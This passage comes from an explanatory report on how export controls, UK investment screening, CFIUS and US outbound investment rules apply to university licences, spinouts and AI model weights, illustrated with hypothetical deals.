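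| EU | 4D004 on the same test; otherwise unlisted | Unlisted | Articles 4 and 5, or a national list under Article 9 |

For the Singapore company, the likely result is the same in all three systems. The university can send the method without a licence if the company's owners and purposes raise no concern. It should not send the model until it has determined whether 4D004 covers it, and it can ask the licensing authority if the answer is unclear.

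### Does 10²⁶ identify dangerous models?

The rule that created 4E091 anticipated that frontier models would need ever more computing power. It noted that leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models several times over each year and planned, by 2030, to train models with many times more operations than any yet released. If computing power had been a reliable guide to capability, a high threshold would have covered the most dangerous models while affecting almost no one else.

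Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ operations. This is strong evidence against that assumption, since the entry would have left the weights of some frontier models uncontrolled. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator that applies a threshold without the developer's own records risks misclassifying models.

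This evidence comes from one company and concerns released models, so it can't show how much compute the most capable unreleased models take. Kaplan still thinks compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute matters, but two models trained with the same amount can differ a great deal in what they can do.

University methods that reduce the number of operations needed for training make the problem worse. Suppose a company would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and a university develops a method that halves that number. The company can then train an equally capable model with 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations, and its weights fall below the control threshold. The method itself was never on the control list. Distillation can have a similar effect. Methods that only save memory do not, because the number of operations stays the same.

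A fixed threshold would also cover many models that are no longer at the frontier. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that developers would train between 45 and 148 models using more than 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Exempting closed models weaker than the best open model would have excluded some of these, but officials would first have had to decide how to compare models.

A single compute threshold is even less suitable for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A protein-design model may be dangerous with a thousandth of the training compute of a chatbot, and a university is much more likely to train such a model than a chatbot.

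Developers can estimate training compute before they start, which is the one real advantage of compute thresholds. Nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. Compute and the subject of the training data are useful for deciding which models to test, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't support using compute alone to decide which weights may leave the country.

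### Should governments control weights at all?

The argument for controlling model weights is that they contain the finished ability and nobody can recall them once they spread. A licence can require the recipient to store them securely. Bureau of Industry and Security officials also argued that delay alone is useful, because it gives developers time to understand each generation of models and build safeguards before the weights spread.

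Refusing a licence for a closed model protects little if anyone can download an open-weight model that is nearly as good. 4E091 therefore exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, but this meant that one powerful open release, possibly from another country, could have removed much of the control. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For a university's own model, the last such point is the decision to publish, which American dual-use law does not control.

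Another objection is that export controls are too burdensome. The Diffusion Rule drew protests from industry and US allies, and the Trump administration said it "stifled American innovation". Most of those complaints were about its limits on chips, so they are less useful for judging the burden of controlling weights alone. Few organisations had a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and hardly any university would have needed a licence. A lower threshold, or one based on what a model can do, would affect many more academics.

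In the US, export controls on model weights also raise a constitutional question, because computer code can be a form of speech and requiring permission before publication can breach the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. A control on sending private weights to a foreign company would be easier to defend than a ban on posting them online.

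These objections do not rule out a narrow control. If testing shows that a model can help an unskilled person make a pathogen or break into protected systems, and no open model can do the same, requiring a licence to export its closed weights could prevent real harm with little effect on research. A list entry could describe the ability, as 4D004 does for hacking tools, but without requiring that the model be specially designed for it. Someone would have to run the tests and keep the entry up to date, and the US took 18 months just to delete 4E091 after deciding to drop it.

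Even a good control on model weights would not cover most of what universities transfer. Training methods, technical advice, small adapters for open-weight models and most safety-relevant techniques are not on any control list unless they serve a listed purpose. Training methods would be hard to list sensibly, because a way to save memory is as useful to a hospital as to an army, and describing it precisely enough to control it would reveal part of the idea. Universities are left with the catch-all controls, which depend heavily on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans. The inventors who have spent weeks answering the Singapore company's questions probably know more about those plans than anyone in the export control office, so the officer should talk to them before deciding that no licence is needed.

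## Screening a deal under the UK's National Security and Investment Act

A transfer that needs no export licence may still need government approval in Britain. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since 4 January 2022, lets ministers review the acquisition of a British company or asset. They can attach conditions to it, block it or reverse it if they find a risk to national security. The Act applies to British and foreign buyers, and to deals of any value.

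The Act makes notification mandatory for some deals and voluntary for others. Anyone who buys more than 25% of a company that works in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. Anyone who acquires an asset, even in those sectors, can go ahead without notifying, but ministers can "call in" the deal for a security review. Taking a licence of intellectual property counts as acquiring an asset, so notification is voluntary for most of the deals a technology transfer office signs.

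### Buying shares in a spinout

The buyer must notify the government if the company does the listed kind of work in the UK and the deal takes the buyer's shares or votes above 25%, above 50% or to 75%, or gives it enough votes to pass or block the company's resolutions. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities, last updated in May 2024, gives the example of a venture capital fund that takes 27% of a quantum technology spinout. The fund needs approval first, even if all its money is British. A university would also need approval to buy shares that raised its own stake in an AI spinout from 20% to 30%.

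If the buyer completes without approval, the acquisition is void, so legally the fund never bought the shares. The buyer can apply afterwards to have the deal validated. The buyer also risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Browne Jacobson's *National Security and Investment Act* adds that individuals can go to prison for up to five years. White & Case's *UK FDI* reports that the government issued no penalties in the year to March 2026. For a young company, the bigger danger is probably that a later investor's lawyers will discover an earlier funding round was void.

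Ministers can also call in a smaller investment if it lets the investor "materially" influence the company's policy. A fund with 15% of the shares and the right to appoint a director may have that influence, although it has no duty to notify.

The review has up to three stages:

1. Officials check that the notification is complete and accept or reject it. No deadline applies. In 2025–26 the median wait was 11 working days for mandatory notifications and 13 for voluntary ones.
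2. The government then has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in, and it usually takes nearly all of them.
3. If it calls the deal in, it has another 30 working days, which it can extend by 45. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement.

The second and third stages can therefore last 105 working days, or about five months, even if the buyer agrees to no extra time. They can last longer because the time the parties spend answering formal requests for information does not count. Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives typical times from call-in to decision of 47 calendar days for deals that the government cleared and 97 for those on which it imposed an order.

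### Taking a licence

The Act sets a low threshold for acquiring control of an asset. A person need only become able to use it, or to direct its use, more than before. The guidance lists software, source code, algorithms, databases and trade secrets as possible assets, and it covers licences that are non-exclusive, non-commercial or limited to research. Unlike export control law, the Act has no exemption for open research, and government funding doesn't exempt a project either.

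An agreement about future results can also qualify. If a foreign company pays for a project and the contract gives it whatever intellectual property comes out, ministers can call in the contract before the researchers have invented anything. The official examples cover most of the routes by which universities pass on AI:

| Arrangement in the guidance | Must anyone notify? | Can ministers call it in? |
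|---|---|---|
| A fund buys 27% of a quantum spinout | Yes, the fund | Yes |
| A university licenses patented technology to its new spinout | No | Yes |
| A company exercises an option to take a non-exclusive licence | No | Yes |
| A foreign company funds research, sits on the steering board and owns the results | No | Yes |
| A foreign company pays for a doctorate and takes the intellectual property | No | Yes |
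| A university shares intellectual property with a joint research centre abroad | No | Yes |
| A company donates money for a laboratory and gets no rights | No | No |

Recruitment is missing from the table because a person is neither an "entity" nor an asset under the Act. If a whole research team moves to a company abroad, ministers have nothing to call in unless the team takes code, equipment or intellectual property with it. Consultancy is less clear, because the definition of an asset includes "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. A contract that gives a company the right to use an inventor's unpublished methods could therefore qualify, though answering general questions for a fee probably wouldn't.

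Ministers can call in a deal only if they reasonably suspect a national security risk. They must do so within six months of learning of the deal and, if the parties had no duty to notify, within five years of its completion. To judge the risk, they consider the asset, the buyer and how much control the buyer gains. An AI licence is more likely to interest them than a licence for a farming technique, and a buyer with military ties raises the risk further, even if it is another university.

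Either the university or the company can voluntarily notify the government of the deal. Clearance is final unless someone gave the government false or misleading information, so getting it removes the risk of a call-in years later. The university may still need an export licence. Before notifying, it can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about the deal.

In Britain, the licence to the Singapore company would be a qualifying acquisition of an asset, even though it cost $40,000. Nobody would have to notify the government about it. If a Chinese firm later bought the Singapore company, the Act would probably not apply unless that company did business in the UK or used the code to serve customers there. Ministers therefore have their best chance to intervene before the university sends the code, but they may not know about the deal by then.

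### The Manchester vision sensors

The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was the University of Manchester's agreement to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company.

An ordinary digital camera records an image and sends every pixel to a separate processor. In SCAMP-5, each of the 256 × 256 pixels has its own small processor, so the chip can analyse a scene while capturing it and send out only the result, such as the position of a moving object. This saves power and time. Manchester researchers have run the chip at up to 100,000 frames a second, and others have used it to run small neural networks. A sensor like this would suit a factory robot or a small drone, and a guided weapon could use it too.

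Beyond research, the licence would have let the company use the technology to develop, test, manufacture and sell products. The university notified the government voluntarily, and on 20 July 2022 the Business Secretary made a final order that stopped the company from acquiring the intellectual property. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), the order was made because the technology had dual-use applications and could be used to build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten national security. This risk would arise, according to the notice, when the intellectual property passed to the company.

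The notice contains no evidence that the company had military customers and doesn't mention China's armed forces. Ministers also didn't explain in it why conditions, such as a ban on military sales, would not have been enough. They may have had intelligence that they couldn't publish. Another university can learn from the notice that a possible future use may be enough to stop a licence to a Chinese company, even if the technology has obvious civilian uses, but it can learn little about where the limit is.

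The order stopped the licence, but engineers in Beijing could still read the papers that the Manchester group had been publishing on its chips for years. They lost the right to use the university's intellectual property, along with any unpublished designs and help that would have come with the licence. That is a real obstacle, because it is hard to manufacture a chip from a paper. A similar order would achieve much less against an AI method that its inventors had already posted online.

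The case also shows a weakness in the voluntary track. Manchester told the government about a deal it had no duty to report, and lost the deal. A less careful university might have signed the same licence without telling the government. That would have avoided the delay, but if ministers had found out within five years, they could have ordered the parties to undo the licence. By then, the company might have built products around it.

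### Orders since Manchester

*Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, counts five prohibitions in 2022–23, none the next year, and one in each of the two years after that. The Manchester case is the only one of the seven in which a university was granting the rights.

In the most recent of these prohibitions, in 2025–26, ministers stopped the graphene company Versarien from transferring equipment and intellectual property to a joint venture with a Chinese materials firm. Versarien had earlier bought 2-DTech, a University of Manchester spinout, though it is not clear that the blocked assets came from 2-DTech. Graphene is not AI, but the case shows that ministers still use their power over assets.

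Ministers more often allow a deal on conditions. In 2025 the American company Quantum Design bought the NanoScience business of Oxford Instruments, which began in 1959 as one of the University of Oxford's first spinouts. The business makes cooling equipment for quantum computers, and ministers required it to keep manufacturing in the UK and supplying customers from there. The condition protects British access to the equipment but does little to stop know-how from reaching the new owner, though that would hardly be a worry with an American buyer.

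### How often the government intervenes

The latest official figures come from the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2026), the annual report for the year to March 2026. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) breaks them down:

| Year to March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,324 |
| of which mandatory | 1,135 |
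| of which voluntary | 147 |
| of which late applications to validate a completed deal | 42 |
| Deals called in | 60 |
| of which nobody had notified | 6 |
| Deals withdrawn after call-in | 4 |
| Final orders | 9 |
| of which blocked the deal | 1 |

Asset deals are never subject to mandatory notification, so any that were reported are counted among the voluntary notifications, along with purchases of companies outside the 17 sectors. The parties therefore told the government about at most 147 asset deals across the whole economy. One large university can sign more research contracts than that in a year. Most of those contracts are harmless, but officials can't use notifications to identify the harmful ones if nobody reports them.

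Officials also look for deals themselves, and they have called in six that nobody had notified. A takeover usually leaves traces in company filings or the press, but a confidential licence between a university and a private company leaves far fewer, so the voluntary track probably works less well for licences than for share purchases.

Academic research is not one of the 17 sectors, yet officials call in a fair number of university deals. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* annual report for 2023–24 links academic research and development to 24% of that year's 41 call-ins, or about ten deals. It also links the field to five of the ten deals that the parties withdrew after a call-in. In 2025–26 the parties withdrew only four deals, two of which involved academic research.

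The government publishes a notice when it makes a final order but not when the parties withdraw, so a university that abandons a licence after a call-in leaves no public explanation. Academic research accounted for about a quarter of call-ins and half of withdrawals in 2023–24, which suggests that the published orders understate the Act's effect on universities. The numbers are small, however, and some of the withdrawn deals may have failed for commercial reasons.

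An investor's links to China affect the risk of a call-in much more than the final result. Investors linked to China accounted for 2% of notifications and 30% of call-ins in 2025–26. Travers Smith reports that they were involved in 32% of the 44 deals the government cleared after a call-in (about 14 deals). They were also involved in three of the nine final orders. A university with a Chinese licensee should expect a longer review, but not necessarily a refusal.

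Travers Smith's breakdown by sector lists none of the nine orders under AI. It lists five under advanced materials and three under data infrastructure, with some orders counted in more than one sector. The absence of AI orders could mean that few risky AI deals took place, or that the most sensitive AI work moves by licence, download or recruitment instead of by the sale of a company, but the figures don't show which explanation is correct.

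### Which AI companies are covered

Under regulations made in 2021, a company falls in the AI sector if it meets two tests. The first is that its work involves technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way designed to approximate human thinking, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. This test covers nearly all modern machine learning.

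Under the second, narrower test, the company must be researching AI, or developing products that use it, for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The regulations don't mention model weights, training compute or general-purpose models. Read literally, they cover a company whose cameras count cattle but may not cover one whose language model drafts contracts for law firms.

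In July 2025 the government proposed a new definition that would leave out companies that only use off-the-shelf AI internally. It would add the development of systems that consumers can't get, or that create or improve AI capabilities or speed up computation. Its two main conditions concerned creating and changing AI systems (Condition A) and testing them (Condition B). The draft came much closer to describing what makes an AI company sensitive, but respondents warned that it could also cover a bank that adjusted a bought-in chatbot and checked that it still worked.

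The government replied on 12 March 2026 in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It promised to split Condition A so that it covers only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. The change would exclude routine business use of AI, the use of systems licensed from others, and some of the changes and tests companies make when installing them.

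On Condition B, respondents suggested limiting the definition to sensitive work, such as safety and security testing of frontier models or technical testing sold as a service. The government agreed to "reconsider" which tests to include, so that the definition covers those with a direct bearing on national security, but it neither accepted nor rejected the respondents' wording.

Some respondents also wanted thresholds for computing power, but the changes the government announced include none. That is probably wise, because many of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10²⁶ operations. Without a threshold, however, the law's reach depends heavily on what counts as "modifying" a system. A spinout that trains a small adapter for an open-weight model is modifying a system in the ordinary sense, but so is a shop that adapts a chatbot to answer questions about refunds.

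Universities took little part in the consultation. The government received 41 responses, 36 of them through its online portal, and higher education institutions sent only about three (8%) of those 36. Most university AI spinouts would fall under a definition that covers creating AI systems, so the sector may have missed a chance to shape the rule.

The new definition needs secondary legislation and was not in force by early December 2026. On 28 September, RUSI's commentary described the changes as still awaiting that legislation, and no amending regulations appear to have reached Parliament since. As Macfarlanes' *What's caught and what's not* advised in the spring, buyers must keep using the 2021 definition until the law changes. Anyone planning a deal that will complete in 2027 should check again shortly before completion, because a purchase that needs no approval at signing may need it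 by completion.

Macfarlanes doubts that the whole package, which also covers other sectors, will reduce the number of filings. The government's estimate ranged from 10 fewer mandatory notifications a year to 35 more.

### A spinout with frontier weights

Suppose a British spinout has raised enough money to train a frontier model, and a foreign fund wants to buy a 30% stake in the company. The fund would almost certainly have to notify the government under the revised definition, because the spinout creates AI systems.

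Under the 2021 definition, whether the fund must notify depends on the purpose of the spinout's work. If the spinout trains or sells the model to find security flaws, it is developing AI for cyber security and the fund must notify. If the spinout calls the model a general assistant, the fund could argue that the company didn't develop it for hacking, even though it can hack. That argument is weak if the company also tests and improves the model's security skills, as frontier developers commonly do. Even if the AI definition doesn't apply, another sector's might. A company that develops software on the export control lists, such as a hacking tool under entry 4D004, is likely to fall under "Military and Dual-Use", and one that designs organisms or proteins may fall under "Synthetic Biology". Because the deal would be void if the fund wrongly decided not to notify, most lawyers would tell it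 to notify.

The fund could avoid the duty to notify by buying only 24% of the shares, or by licensing the weights instead. A licence would give it the whole model, yet notification would be voluntary. Ministers could call in the licence, but they would have to act quickly because they can't recall weights that the fund has copied. The five-year call-in period is therefore much less useful for weights than for companies, whose shares a buyer can be made to sell years later. **Mandatory notification for transfers of frontier weights** would close this gap and burden few universities, because hardly any of them have such weights to license.

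An open release lets anyone who downloads the weights use an asset, so each download by a company might count as an acquisition. Ministers have not published an order against an open release, and they would probably struggle to enforce one after the first day.

### A spinout that tests frontier models

A company that tests AI models may hold secrets even if it doesn't build any. It may know which prompts get past a developer's safeguards, hold questions about making pathogens, or have access to a version of a model with its safeguards removed. A foreign owner could learn a lot from these.

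Under the current definition, a spinout that tests whether models can break into computer systems probably counts as researching AI for cyber security. One that tests whether models deceive their users or help with biological weapons may fall outside all three purposes. This difference is hard to justify, since losing the biological tests could be more dangerous.

The July 2025 draft would probably have covered both companies through Condition B. The March 2026 response makes the outcome uncertain again, but the government is unlikely to leave out tests for hacking and weapons knowledge, which seem to have the most direct bearing on national security. Tests for bias or factual accuracy are more likely to be excluded. The study of deceptive behaviour lies somewhere in between, and founders of a company doing this work can't safely predict whether it will be covered until they see the regulations.

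Mandatory notification would not stop such a company from raising money. The government cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed in 2025–26 without calling them in. But a two-month wait could still hurt a small testing company that needs cash to pay next month's salaries, so the founders should start the process before they run short.

### A bare licence of a safety technique

A university never has to notify the government when it licenses an interpretability tool or a method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The revised definition will not change this, because it concerns companies rather than assets. However, a technique with economic value counts as an asset, so ministers can call in the licence for review.

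Whether a university should notify voluntarily depends mostly on the buyer and on how much of the technique is unpublished. If the university has already posted the method and code under an open licence, a separate contract may give the company little that it couldn't already use, and there is little for ministers to protect. There is more to protect if the contract covers a confidential set of tests for dangerous abilities, particularly if it comes with staff who can explain how models pass or fail. If a company with links to a foreign military wants to license such tests, the university should notify and send nothing until it has an answer.

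When the buyer is ordinary, notifying the government may not be worth the delay. The median times for voluntary notifications in 2025–26 add up to 43 working days, about two months, before the government clears the deal or calls it in. A safety team that wants to fix a model before release may not be able to wait that long. A short written record of who the buyer is, who owns it and what it plans to do with the technique will usually be enough, and the university can use it to answer ministers if they ask about the licence later.

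## Screening a deal under US investment rules

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, can usually act only when a foreign investor buys into an American business. American law has no equivalent of the British power to call in a university's licence for review. A separate Treasury programme restricts American investment in Chinese technology companies, and the government is now rewriting the programme's rules on AI. A technology transfer office may need to check the CFIUS rules when a foreign investor wants shares in a spinout, and the Treasury rules when the university itself takes shares in a company abroad.

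### What CFIUS can review

CFIUS is a group of federal departments and agencies led by the Treasury. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions, or refer the deal to the president, who can block it or order the buyer to sell.

The oldest power of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) covers any deal that gives a foreign person control of a US business, in any sector and at any price. The statute, as published on govinfo, defines control as the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", whether or not the holder uses it. The definition sets no minimum shareholding, so a fund with 20% of a spinout's shares could have control if it can also choose the chief executive and decide which contracts the company signs.

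The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) extended the committee's reach to some smaller stakes. A summary of the reform on govinfo describes these as non-controlling investments that combine an equity interest with access to information, rights, or involvement in decisions. CFIUS can review such an investment, however small, if it meets two conditions:

- The company is a "TID US business", short for technology, infrastructure and data. It develops or makes critical technology, owns or services certain critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data.
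- The investor gets access to important unpublished technical information, a seat on the board or the right to observe its meetings, or a say in the company's decisions about its technology, infrastructure or data that goes beyond voting its shares.

A foreign investor who buys 10% of a spinout and gets only dividends and an ordinary vote is therefore outside the committee's powers.

### How a spinout becomes a covered business

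A spinout normally counts as a US business once its founders have set it up in the US and begun work, which may be years before it has a product. From then on, CFIUS can review a foreign takeover. Whether CFIUS can review a smaller foreign stake depends on what the company makes and what data it holds.

"Critical technology" is a legal category built mostly from the export control lists. It includes items on the military list, dual-use items that the Commerce Department controls for reasons such as national security or weapons proliferation, certain nuclear items, and dangerous pathogens. It also includes "emerging and foundational" technologies that Commerce controls under a law Congress passed alongside FIRRMA. It does not include unlisted (EAR99) items.

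Selling the memory-saving training method therefore does not make a spinout a TID business, however high the demand for the method. A spinout formed around the flaw-finding model is a TID business if the model falls under entry 4D004, which covers hacking tools. The founders should also check the rest of their software, because some encryption software is on the control list and a company that writes its own may qualify for that reason alone.

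The data a company holds can bring it under the rules even if it has no listed technology. One example in FindLaw's copy of the regulations is a credit reporting agency that keeps consumer reports on more than a million people. A medical AI spinout with identifiable health records for more than a million patients could be covered for the same reason.

### From export classification to a mandatory filing

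Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but the parties must file in two situations, both of which involve a TID business. The first is when an investor in which a foreign government has a large stake buys at least 25% of the business's votes. The second depends on export classification.

Suppose a fund in Singapore wants 10% of the flaw-finding spinout and a seat on its board. The parties would work through these steps:

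1. They classify everything the spinout makes or develops. Here, they conclude that the model falls under 4D004.
2. They look up why Commerce controls it. The reason for 4D004 is national security, so the model is a critical technology. An item controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons would not be.
3. They check what rights the investor will get. The board seat makes this 10% stake reviewable.
4. They ask whether exporting the model to the investor would require a licence. For 4D004 and Singapore, it would. They must also ask this about any foreign person with 25% or more of the votes in the fund, so a Chinese shareholder behind a European fund can change the answer.
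5. They look for an exception. CFIUS recognises only a few of the exceptions in export law, and the one for cybersecurity work is not among them. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are exempt from filing.
6. If no exception applies, they file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

The test is hypothetical, so the spinout may have to file even if it never plans to send the fund any code. The regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in February 2026, define "U.S. regulatory authorization" for the fourth step and set a special measure of voting interest for determining which shareholders count. The penalty for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

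For the memory-saving spinout, the analysis stops at the second step. It also stops there for a general-purpose model's weights, however capable the model, because no entry on the control list describes them. The deleted entry 4E091 would have made some closed weights a critical technology. A letter like the one Commerce sent Anthropic might do so for a particular model, since Commerce relied partly on its power over emerging technologies in that letter, but nobody has tested that argument.

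| Foreign party's deal | Can CFIUS review it? | Must the parties file? |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses the memory-saving method from the university | No | No |
| Buys 10% of a spinout that has only that method, with a board seat | Only if its rights amount to control | No |
| Buys 10% of the flaw-finding spinout, with a board seat | Yes, if 4D004 covers the model | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Buys 10% of the flaw-finding spinout, with no special rights or access | No | No |
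| Buys all of a spinout whose only sensitive asset is a frontier model's weights | Yes | No |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because CFIUS has staff who search for unfiled deals and it can open a review years after closing. Any competent lawyer would tell a Chinese company to file before buying an American frontier developer. The second row describes a more serious gap. An investor could sit on the board of a company with powerful unlisted weights and see its technical plans, yet still be outside CFIUS's powers unless the company was a TID business for some other reason.

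The rules treat companies that develop safety-relevant techniques just as unevenly. A spinout that tests whether models can break into computers may own attack software that falls under 4D004, while one that studies how models represent facts, or whether they deceive their users, probably has no critical technology.

Parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which it reviews for 45 days and can investigate for another 45. Clearance normally protects the deal from later review. In February 2026 the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) asked for ideas on streamlining the process, including through a programme for investors the committee already knows. Faster clearance would help a spinout that is running out of money, but it would not change which technologies count as critical.

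### Why a bare licence usually falls outside

A licence doesn't normally give the recipient control of a business or shares in one. The definition of a US business is broad and may well include the university, but licensing one method does not give the recipient control of the university. The Singapore deal therefore falls outside the committee's powers, even though it includes help from the inventors.

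CFIUS could review a licence that comes with enough other assets to make up a business. For example, if a foreign company takes an exclusive licence to everything a spinout has developed, hires its engineers, and takes over its customer contracts and equipment, CFIUS can treat the deal as a purchase of the business. The 2018 reform also lets the committee review arrangements designed to evade its scrutiny.

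A deal that began as a licence can fall under the investment rules if it comes to involve shares. Young companies often raise money through notes that convert into shares, and the investor's rights under those notes may matter even before they convert. An officer reviewing a licence should therefore ask for any side agreement about investment, including options and board observers.

### The licensing provision Congress dropped in 2018

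CFIUS might have had power over some licences if Congress had passed FIRRMA as Senator John Cornyn introduced it in November 2017. That bill, S. 2098, covered any arrangement, such as a joint venture, in which a US critical technology company contributed both intellectual property and associated support to a foreign person. It excluded ordinary customer relationships and left the details to regulations.

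Because of the word "both", a university's patent licence alone would have fallen outside the bill, whereas code plus a week of the inventors' help looks like what the drafters had in mind. The bill also defined critical technology more broadly than the final Act does. The bill's definition included emerging technologies that could be essential to America's technological advantage over certain countries, whether or not they were on an export control list. CFIUS could have used that wording to review an unlisted AI method. It's less clear whether a university would have counted as a "critical technology company", or whether a paying licensee would have been an ordinary customer.

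The bill's supporters argued that Chinese companies were obtaining American know-how through joint ventures because CFIUS could review only takeovers and investments. An export control list describes items in advance, but CFIUS could have looked at the whole relationship, including what the partner already had and who backed it.

IBM and other technology companies objected that the committee would have to review a huge number of routine commercial agreements, many already covered by export controls. They also warned that foreign customers would turn to suppliers in countries without such a rule. Committees in both chambers dropped the provision in May 2018. Congress relied instead on a new export control law, passed together with FIRRMA that August, which required the government to identify and control emerging and foundational technologies.

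The companies had a good point about volume. CFIUS handles a few hundred filings a year, while American universities alone sign thousands of licences. But the substitute has done little for AI. More than eight years after the compromise, the control list still has no general entry for training methods or model weights. A narrower version of the dropped provision, limited to a few countries and to deals that include technical help, would have addressed much of the companies' objection.

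### Proposals to review university gifts and contracts

Three years later, the Senate tried to bring universities under CFIUS directly. The leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee introduced the proposal in April 2021 as part of the Strategic Competition Act, and the Senate passed a version that June in the larger US Innovation and Competition Act.

The provision would have covered a foreign gift or contract worth at least $1 million, or several from the same source for the same purpose that reached that total over two years. The gift or contract also had to relate to critical technologies and potentially give the foreign party access to important unpublished technical information. A gift or contract with conditions that gave the foreign party control could qualify too.

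Supporters said a foreign company could get the same access by sponsoring a laboratory as by buying into a spinout, but only the purchase could face a review. Universities already had to report large foreign gifts under Section 117 of the Higher Education Act, but the government cannot stop a contract through that reporting requirement.

University associations, led by the American Council on Education, replied that the proposal duplicated export controls and reporting rules. They also feared that reviews would delay research and drive away legitimate sponsors. They doubted that a committee set up to examine company takeovers could judge thousands of academic agreements. Congress left the provision out of the CHIPS and Science Act, which it passed in 2022 in place of the larger bill.

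The access test would have excluded most donations for buildings and scholarships, so the proposal was more selective than a review of all foreign money. But it would have been weak on AI because it was limited to critical technologies. The Singapore deal would have escaped review because of its price and because its method was not on the list of those technologies. The $19 million Tongfang agreement in Shenzhen might also have escaped, because it concerned the intellectual property of a joint institute located in China. Congress could therefore have closed one gap in the law and still missed the AI cases that critics of universities cite most often.

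### Investment by Americans in Chinese AI

The Treasury's outbound programme, in force since 2 January 2025, applies to "US persons", which includes American organisations, citizens and permanent residents, as well as anyone in the US. It prohibits some investments in companies connected to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and requires investors to report others within 30 days after closing. The executive order behind it addressed both money and the "intangible benefits" that come with American investment, such as help from experienced managers and introductions to customers.

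Investors have to apply the rules themselves. The Treasury Department does not review transactions case by case, and anyone who reports one should expect only an acknowledgement, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The department's proposal for new rules, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), says it received about 100 reports in the programme's first 21 months. A low number could mean that investors avoided Chinese AI and chip companies or that some deals went unreported. The proposal says the Treasury has also been watching for unreported investments.

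The current AI rules combine the intended use with training compute. The law firm Pillsbury sets out the reporting rules in a chart, including a threshold of 10²³ operations. The threshold for a ban is 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By the usual estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters passes 10²³ after about 2.4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ operations

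A fairly small company can train such a model. Apertus, the Swiss university model, used 67 times as much compute, which was still below 10²⁵ operations. If a Chinese company had trained Apertus for ordinary civilian use, an American investor could have bought a stake in the company but would have had to report it.

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing these rules under the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which Congress passed in December 2025. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that investors could no longer put money into a covered company that develops any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system".

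| What the Chinese company develops | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| AI trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations | Report, if no ban applies | Prohibited |
| AI intended for cybersecurity or controlling robots | Report, if no ban applies | Prohibited |
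| Other AI | No duty | Prohibited |

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to rapid progress, which has left no single benchmark that can identify advanced models. Anthropic's disclosures exposed the same weakness in the 10²⁶ threshold for exports. A flat ban removes the need to measure compute, but it would treat a company that makes crop-sorting robots like one that trains frontier models.

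Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, defends screening by arguing that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can". Wiseman and Tang (2026) quote him in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* and report that the proposed rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude stock purchases. Rhodium Group describes concerns that American investors would lose deals to unrestricted European rivals and that foreign companies would come to see American executives as a liability. Both concerns are plausible. China also has other sources of money, so the ban would achieve most where American investors bring expertise that others can't replace.

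The proposal would add Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the list of countries. It also names Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, though Stan (2026) reports in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* that the Treasury does not think Venezuela meets the definition today. Biotechnology would become a prohibited sector, which matters to universities with protein-design spinouts.

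Comments on the proposal are due on 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), notes that the Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027, that the proposal isn't retroactive, and that the existing rules apply in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, the Act's provisions last seven years.

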